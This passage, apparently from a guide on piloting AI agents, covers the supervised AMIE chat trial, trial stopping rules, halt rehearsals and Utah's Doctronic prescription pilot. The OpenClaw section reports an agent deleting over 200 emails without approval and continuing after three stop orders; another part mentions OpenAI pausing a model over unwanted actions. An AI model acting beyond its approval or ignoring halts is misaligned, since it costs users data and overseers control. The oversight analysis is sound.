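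The protocol also scheduled a pause that would happen even if nothing went wrong. After the first ten patients, the team stopped recruiting until staff had reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They made no changes and continued. A scheduled pause can catch problems that nobody noticed at the time. The water company could add one with little extra work by having a second person check the first five review sheets before case 6.

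### What zero stops can show

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. By the formula used for the water company's batch, zero stops in 100 conversations are compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. But after 50 conversations the team switched AMIE from one Gemini model to a faster one because replies had become slow. The researchers expected little loss of performance. Under the water company's rule, the switch would have ended the batch. Each model handled only 50 conversations, so the upper limit for either one alone is about 6%.

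A count of stops also leaves out smaller interventions, such as the three remarks supervisors made to patients during or at the end of a chat. One clarified symptoms to rule out an emergency, and another when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two arguably came close to meeting the clinical harm criterion, which relied on the supervisor's judgement. Supervisors also have less reason to interrupt if they can correct an error a few minutes later. A pilot team should therefore log every remark and its cause. Three remarks in 100 conversations are compatible with a true rate of 0.6% to 8.5%.

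A conversation can also finish safely but give the wrong answer. Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's suggestions with the final diagnoses of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, using records from the following eight weeks. In ten cases, AMIE's list contained neither the final diagnosis nor anything very close to it, and a supervisor watching the chat usually couldn't have known.

The patients most likely to trigger a stop were largely absent from the trial. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Two such patients got through because the reason on their booking was not what they wanted to discuss, and the team excluded them once this emerged in the chat. The water company's customer whose attached letter reported a death was a similar case. Participants were younger than the practice's usual urgent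 patients, and they knew a doctor was watching, which may have affected what they typed. No participant needed emergency care, so the trial cannot show whether AMIE would have recognised someone who did.

The count also depends on the supervisors' attention. They described their role as mostly observational, so their vigilance may have faded. An actor playing a patient with chest pain could test this, in the same way as a planted error. The later appointment was a further safeguard, but a limited one, because in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit.

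The result is reasonable evidence that screened adults can have such conversations with a physician supervising, without frequent, obvious danger, but it does not justify removing the physician. Google's parent company funded the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. A nationwide randomised study with the company Included Health is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

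### Holding a study and ending it

AMIE's supervisors could end a single conversation. Early drug trials also need rules for when to put the whole study on *hold*, which suspends dosing while someone investigates, and when to end it.

Abouyannis, FitzGerald and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE-1*, set out such rules for unithiol, a treatment for metal poisoning that may also work against snake venom. The protocol gives the drug to 64 healthy Kenyan volunteers in groups of eight. Dosing within a group goes on hold if one of these events occurs and the drug is a reasonably possible cause:

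- One volunteer has a serious adverse event.
- Two or more severe adverse events occur.
- Two or more volunteers have similar symptoms that are clinically relevant or intolerable.

*Serious* refers to consequences, such as a hospital stay or a threat to life, while *severe* refers to intensity. A severe headache that passes by evening isn't necessarily serious. A material error in a pilot is closer to *serious* than to *severe*.

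An independent safety board must then meet before anyone receives another dose. It has at least three members, including a statistician and a clinician who knows local conditions. The board can have the team repeat a dose, lower it or raise it in smaller steps. The researchers who run the trial attend the meetings but cannot resume it on their own.

Medical follow-up of the volunteers continues during a hold. An office pilot can easily neglect the equivalent, which is checking work that has already gone out. When the water company paused at case 9, clerks had already sent replies based on earlier drafts, and someone should have checked those replies that afternoon for outdated prices.

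Other trials vary the response according to how certain the cause is. In *Safety and Immunogenicity Study of Multiclade HIV-1 Adenoviral Vector Vaccine*, the stopping rules applied after one grade 4 event (the most severe grade short of death) if the vaccine was probably or definitely the cause. If the vaccine was only a possible cause, the safety board discussed whether to pause, as it did after any grade 3 event with at least a possible link to the vaccine. The water company already pauses at once for a leak of customer data. It could likewise send an odd draft with no clear cause to the team leader for a same-day decision.

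The grounds for ending a trial are usually broader. *AML-VAC-XS15-01*, a protocol for a leukaemia vaccine, lists as grounds more than three serious adverse events related to the vaccine, a significant number of related deaths, and evidence that the treatment does not work. Its safety board advises the sponsor whether to modify, continue or terminate the trial.

An automatic stop can be too strict. Applied Clinical Trials describes an early drug trial that had to stop when participants developed moderate diarrhoea. The protocol had put them on a high-fibre diet, and similar drugs were known to speed up the gut. If the team had anticipated the diarrhoea, it could have required a safety review instead of a stop. Before setting an automatic stop, a pilot team should ask which faults it expects from the earlier tests.

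A hold can be short even when the stakes are high. AstraZeneca halted its Covid-19 vaccine trial on 6 September 2020 and resumed it in Britain on 12 September, BioWorld reports. During the hold, independent committees and international regulators reviewed the safety data, and the British regulator agreed to the restart. The restart approvals came with conditions, according to minutes published by the UK government (2020).

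### The agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on whether AI systems do what people intend. She had been trying out OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home and took messages from her phone. According to TechBriefly (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting, but it deleted more than 200 emails without that approval.

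In an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, Yue says the main inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary. The agent lost Yue's instruction to wait in this step.

At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. The deletions ended only when she killed all the processes on the machine, according to a message she later sent the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

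OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the agent as ignoring Yue's commands. If Yue is right, this is misleading about her original instruction, which was no longer in the text the model was working from. Storing the instruction where compaction cannot remove it would help if the instruction was lost, but not if the model disregarded an instruction it still had. Yue's explanation does not account for the failure of her messages telling the agent to stop, which were only minutes old.

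The news reports and the database entry all rely on one person's posts and screenshots, so they can't establish how often agents behave this way. But a single case is enough reason for a pilot not to rely on a typed message as the only way to stop the agent.

The agent did well on the test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was too small to expose the fault. Another month of the same test would probably have gone just as well. The hospital model that had only seen processed images failed for a similar reason. Before starting the first case, a pilot team should therefore try its longest available file on the agent. The water company could choose an account with fifteen years of letters, give the agent an instruction at the start, and check whether it still follows that instruction at the end.

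### Limits that do not depend on the agent's memory

Yue had described a draft-only task, but her agent could also delete emails, so her instruction was the only thing protecting the inbox. With read-only access, the agent would still have lost the instruction, but its attempts to delete emails would have failed.

Some tasks need write access, but the system the agent writes to can limit how much it changes. Before a halt takes effect, an agent makes roughly as many changes as its speed multiplied by the delay. At one change a second, a three-minute delay allows 180 changes. If the mail system accepts only 20 changes an hour from the agent's account, the same delay allows no more than 20. It also helps if the agent can only move messages to a review folder, because its owner can move them back.

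A pilot tests whether an agent should have more access, so inconvenience is a weak objection to narrow permissions at this stage. They do make the agent less convenient, and someone who wants it to clear an inbox may reasonably be disappointed by a list of suggestions.

### Rehearsing the halt before case one

A team has several ways to halt an agent, and each relies on something different.

| Way to halt | What has to work | How it can fail |
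|---|---|---|
| Send the agent a message | The agent reads the message and obeys it | The agent carries on, as in Yue's inbox |
| End its processes on the machine | Somebody can reach the machine | That person is elsewhere, or a second copy is running |
| Withdraw its access to email and records | The other systems refuse its requests | An open session stays valid for a while |

Withdrawing access is usually the best first step, because it works even if the agent keeps running. Someone can then end the processes. The water company's IT security lead tested this by disabling the agent's account in the middle of a draft, but the person who sets up a system is seldom the one on duty when it fails. A fuller rehearsal takes perhaps an hour:

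1. The team starts the agent on a closed case with a long file.
2. The person who will be on duty halts it, using the phone or computer and the login she has on an ordinary day. Nobody helps her.
3. A colleague measures the time from her decision to the agent's last action in the logs of the email and case systems. A message from the agent that it has stopped does not count.
4. They look for anything still running, such as a scheduled job or a second copy.
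5. Her deputy repeats the exercise.

The acceptable delay in stopping an agent depends on what it can do. If it can only save drafts, a ten-minute delay may be harmless, since the result is a few extra files in a folder. If it can delete or send, the team should aim to stop it within seconds and also limit the number of actions it can take.

The rehearsal should include the equipment for watching the agent. In the Boston trial, supervisors named logins, microphones and screen-sharing permissions as the main obstacles, and some patients needed help before they could start. Patients also could not take part on a phone because they had to share their screens. The protocol should specify whether a supervisor should end a live conversation if the shared screen cuts out.

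### Conditions for a restart

After Yue killed the processes, her agent replied that it had violated her instruction and would not do so again. The reply did not change the agent's permissions or the way its software shortens long sessions, so it was no reason to let the agent continue.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal use of a long-running model after it took unwanted actions. The company then replayed a small set of those incidents with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the actions and missed only minor ones. Based on that test, it restored limited access with a monitor that can pause a session until the user has examined it and decided whether to continue.

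OpenAI judged its own test, whereas the snakebite trial requires review by an independent board. A small organisation can hardly convene such a board for 24 billing disputes, but it can ask someone outside the pilot team to read the account of the cause and the replay results before the named person allows a restart. The system should also block restarts by anyone without that authority, and a colleague who lacks it should test the block during the rehearsal by trying to restart the agent.

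## Prescription renewals in Utah: moving from one reviewed batch to the next

After a good first batch, an organisation has to decide how much checking it can give up. In Utah, the state government and the company Doctronic settled this in a contract before their pilot began. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients with long-term conditions. In the first stage, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later, physicians review renewals after they have gone out, and eventually they review only a sample. The AI's renewals are drafts only in the first stage, and the published results cover only that stage.

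The pilot needed special permission because state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah officials waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

### What the AI may renew

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the details with dispensing records held by the Surescripts network. It then asks whether the medicine works, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new allergies or changes in her health.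 Finally, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.

Doctronic's AI cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or examine a patient. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that pharmacists, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

The agreement lists 192 drugs and drug combinations, from vitamin E to the blood thinner apixaban. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion was not strict, because the same memorandum proposes requiring current laboratory values before Doctronic renews apixaban, and a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone,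 a diuretic.

### Three phases without pass marks

| Phase | Cases | Physician review | Measures added in this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, physicians' agreement with the AI, technical completion |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
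| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision for that phase's 1,000 patients. The agreement sets no deadline for the review, so a physician who finds a mistake after a week may have to contact a patient who has already taken home a 90-day supply.

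Phase three has a much larger gap. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten are unsafe. A 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 65% chance. Even when the sample includes one, the other nine patients will usually depend on a pharmacist noticing the problem.

The agreement names the measures for each phase but sets no minimum for any of them, so the sponsor can decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric prescriptions, does set minimums. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and 99% of the next 1,000. Four disagreements in the first 250 would pass, and five would fail. Even this strict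 threshold would let some weaker systems through, since an AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass the first 250 about one time in eight.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the numbers of accepted and denied requests, how often physicians agreed with each kind of decision, complaints, and excerpts from a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it learns about. This depends on patients telling the company, and a patient may not connect a fall with a pill renewed months earlier.

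Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But no event automatically pauses the AI. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state added such a rule for newer pilots that start treatments. If one of those pilots has a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure, every case immediately returns to physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours.

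### 250 patients in all, or 250 renewals per group?

Sources differ on when the first phase ends. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relays a Politico story from January 2026, describes physician review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement sets a much lower threshold of 250 patients in total and does not mention classes.

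Utah has since raised the number of prescriptions Doctronic must fill before the pilot advances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the threshold when the pilot began was 250 prescriptions in all, but now each group of medications advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must also approve each move.

The list has 192 drugs, so 250 cases average 1.3 per drug. Even if patients were equally likely to ask for each drug, about 52 drugs would probably never appear. Real requests are less even, because far more people take lisinopril than flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, so more drugs would go untested. A patient may ask for several renewals, which would add some cases, but probably not enough to change this.

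The dangers also differ between drugs. The original list included five drugs that prevent blood clots. If cases were spread evenly across the list, these drugs would account for six or seven of the first 250. If physicians found no unsafe renewals in six cases, the true rate for these drugs could still be as high as 39%. By the calculation used for the water company's batch, the upper limit falls to 1.2% with 250 clean cases in that group alone.

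The state's FAQ does not define the groups. If they are the nine classes in the original list, physicians will have to approve about 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list can move to phase two. Groups with few requests, perhaps eye drops for glaucoma, could stay in phase one for the entire pilot. That would be a drawback for the company, but it is the right result, since nobody yet knows how the AI handles those requests. A group's results can also hide differences between drugs. The heart and blood pressure group has about 40 drugs, so 250 cases average only about six per drug.

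The water company could relax its checks for each type of dispute separately, in the same way. If its next batches contained many disputes about estimated readings and only two about leaks, the company could check the agent's replies about readings more lightly while clerks continued to check every line of the replies about leaks.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the same percentages. The last column applies them to an imaginary 1,000 requests.

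| Result | Share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found renewal appropriate | About 6% of recommendations | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | About 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
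| Physician agreed with passing it on | 69% of these | 193 |
| Physician found the AI overcautious | 31% of these | 87 |

Neither outlet gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The percentages could come from as few as 46 requests. In that case, the AI would have recommended 33 renewals, the first physician would have accepted 30 of them, and a second physician would have accepted two of the other three.

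The missing request count makes a large difference. With 46 requests, the true share of recommendations that neither physician would accept could be from 0.1% to 16%. With 250 requests the range would be about 1% to 6%, and with 1,000 about 2% to 5%. An organisation should always publish the count beside any percentage from a pilot.

The state also has some evidence about severity. In a status update after about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". This is mildly reassuring, but the ratings cover only the cases where a physician objected.

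Before the pilot, the main evidence came from Doctronic's own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care involves diagnosing a new problem, while a renewal depends on what has changed since the original prescription. The lower agreement in the first five months is a good reason to run a reviewed batch on the real task, even if a system has scored well on another.

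### What the 97% measures

Fierce Healthcare also reports that the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is more lenient than the 91% figure, even though it involves two physicians. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

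In about 6% of cases, the first physician objected to the recommendation and the second did not. If the second physician had reviewed all the recommendations and both were equally strict, we would expect about another 6% in which the first agreed and the second objected. Only about 85% of the recommendations would then have had both physicians' approval.

All three figures can describe the same AI:

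- Both physicians approve about 85%.
- One physician approves 91%.
- At least one of two approves 97%.

The choice between the 91% and 97% agreement figures could decide whether a pilot moves on. For its newer pilots that start treatments, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before prior review can end. Doctronic's AI would fail that test at 91% and pass at 97%, but would miss Legion's 98% threshold either way. A protocol therefore has to define agreement, including how to count cases after a second opinion, before anyone sees a result.

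A second physician may be worth consulting, because doctors differ in how much information they want and the first objection could have come from an unusually cautious reviewer. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, claims that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is plausible, since by the calculation above two equally strict physicians would agree in about 88% of the cases. But to measure how often physicians agree, the second physician would have to review a random share of the approved cases as well as the disputed ones.

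Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that every renewal was safe, because the physicians judged each one on the information the AI had gathered. The state's memorandum lists what a dispensing record may lack, including recent blood tests, new diagnoses and hospital notes. If a hospital doctor stopped a woman's blood pressure drug last month and she doesn't mention it, the old prescription may still look active. The AI would recommend renewing it, and two physicians could easily agree.

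The memorandum decides against making Doctronic obtain each patient's full health record, because many patients have no regular doctor, and pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics already renew prescriptions without a full record. It recommends that Doctronic instead ask patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason when a patient declines both. This keeps the service open to people who might otherwise go without medicine. But the memorandum concedes that missing information matters most in treating long-term conditions, which are what the pilot covers.

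### Doctronic's own physicians as checkers

The physicians who reviewed the AI's recommendations worked for Doctronic. The company benefits when they agree with the AI, because a good record would let it move to phases with less review. Becker's Hospital Review reports that it charges $4 per renewal, which would probably not pay for a physician's careful review. This doesn't mean the reviewers were dishonest, and they objected to 9% of the recommendations and remain open to malpractice claims. But they are as prone to automation bias as other reviewers, and the company has little reason to look for mistakes they missed.

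The physicians judged 31% of the AI's referrals overcautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. The state's office, quoted by TechTarget, welcomes overcaution in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Starting cautiously seems better, because missing a necessary referral may put a patient in hospital, whereas an unnecessary one only takes some of the patient's time.

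The state has started an independent review, which its slides describe as third-party validation of the reported data. If the reviewers confirm only that Doctronic counted its physicians' verdicts correctly, they will not learn whether the verdicts were right. To check that, outside physicians would have to read a random sample of cases, including approved ones, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first verdict. The state's FAQ, updated for the pilots of October 2026, describes outside evaluators but gives no findings about Doctronic.

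A third party has already tried to trick the AI and reported potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The state's office concluded that the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely and that controlled substances remain blocked. That test covered only the AI. Phase one also offered a safe chance to test the physicians with planted errors, such as a recommended renewal for an invented patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, a sign of bleeding.

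In the first stage of Utah's newer pilots that start treatments, two independent physicians licensed in the state must now approve every prescription. A small organisation can easily add independent review by asking someone who will not benefit from the agent's success, such as a colleague in another department, to recheck a few approved drafts.

### The medical board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises on the licensing of physicians, wrote to the state on 20 April and strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. It had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a physician has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether the drug still works and whether a new medicine has made it dangerous. It warned that patients who keep renewing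 without this assessment can stay on poor treatment for years.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was still in phase one, so a licensed physician reviewed and approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. They also said that practising clinicians had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They invited the board to review the data and future proposals.

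The state had the better argument about immediate danger. The board's letter cited no injured patient, and a suspension would have stopped the collection of evidence at the stage with the most protection. But the state's reply was weaker on the board's main concern. A physician who approves a renewal from a summary, without the patient's blood tests, may not be making the reassessment the board described. Prior approval is also temporary by design, so it cannot justify the phases that follow.

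Other critics focused on those later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. This position is compatible with continuing phase one, which could supply some of that evidence if outsiders checked it. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work.

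The dispute changed the pilot. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and the state took up several of them in a memorandum of 6 May. It proposed removing flecainide from the drug list and asking every patient on a blood thinner about signs of bleeding before each renewal. It also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills. Officials might have found these problems before patients used the system if they had first shown the plan to the board.

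### Changes to the pilot while it was running

Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law who sits on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, warned early on about *scope creep*. According to TechTarget's summary of her commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny that the original version received. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if a faulty renewal injures a patient.

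The changes so far have mostly made the pilot more restrictive. The state has shortened the drug list, raised the threshold for passing the first stage and asked for more questions before risky renewals. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Evidence from tablet renewals would not settle whether adding injectables is wise.

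Mello's concern applies more directly to the AI itself. The agreement provides for using clinical outcomes to train the AI and for regularly updating its guidelines, but it has no rule that restarts the count of 250 after an update. An update would end the batch under the fixed-batch rule, but in Utah a group could reach 250 with renewals from several versions of the AI.

A year-long service can hardly freeze its software, since a new drug safety warning may require an update the same day. A workable compromise would be to record the software version with every decision, report agreement separately for each version, and restart the count after any change meant to make the AI approve more renewals.

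According to the state's status update, the office and Doctronic also agreed to change what data they collect, putting core safety measures first and leaving economic and public health outcomes for later. This is a sensible priority, and the original agreement had already placed patient satisfaction and speed in phase three. But as the update acknowledges, the office has no robust evidence of benefit yet, only anecdotes about things like round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

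Showing that the AI helps people keep taking their medicine also requires knowing how often similar patients missed doses before they used it. Before its agent drafted anything, the water company recorded that a clerk needs 16 minutes for a reply. Utah could have recorded the rate of missed doses in phase one at little risk to anyone.

### New companies before and after the results

| Date | Event |
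|---|---|
| October 2025 | Utah and Doctronic sign the agreement |
| January 2026 | Utah announces the pilot |
| By 23 April 2026 | Legion Health's agreement is public |
| May 2026 | Utah publishes Doctronic's five-month results |
| October 2026 | Utah announces pilots with August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness |

Legion expanded into psychiatric drugs before the first results from Doctronic were published. The three October pilots came after those results, but no findings from the independent review had been published by then.

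Two of the three also go beyond renewals. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), August AI's system may only refill existing prescriptions, but Nolla Health's will prescribe acne treatments, and Expect Fitness's will plan exercises for women with pelvic floor disorders. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) notes that these systems could ultimately provide care plans and medicines without human review. Doctronic's results provide little evidence about whether another company's software can judge acne from a photograph.

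Utah can reasonably defend approving the new pilots because each begins with its own period of prior review. Approving them does not rely on Doctronic's record in the way that removing physicians from Doctronic's renewals would. None of the three had started by early October, according to *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* (2026), and each company needs written approval before it can move to a later phase. The newer agreements are also stricter. Before the pilots that start treatments can leave prior review, they must go hundreds of cases without missing a *hard stop*, a condition such as pregnancy that must always block a prescription. In the final stage, physicians must review at least 10% of cases, compared with as little as 5% for Doctronic.

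Review capacity is a more practical worry. Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) that the state used its slides to ask the medical board for help with about 40 new proposals, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on. An office that has to examine 40 plans has less time to read one company's disagreements closely. The same can happen in a business that approves a second and third agent while its reviewers are still learning what the first one gets wrong.

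Doctronic was still in phase one when Fierce Healthcare reported on the five-month results, and the state's FAQ does not name any drug group that has passed the new gate. The company's first term ends in October 2026, and it can continue only if the state extends that term. The most useful figures for that decision would be how many renewals physicians have reviewed in each group and how many of those the first physician rejected.
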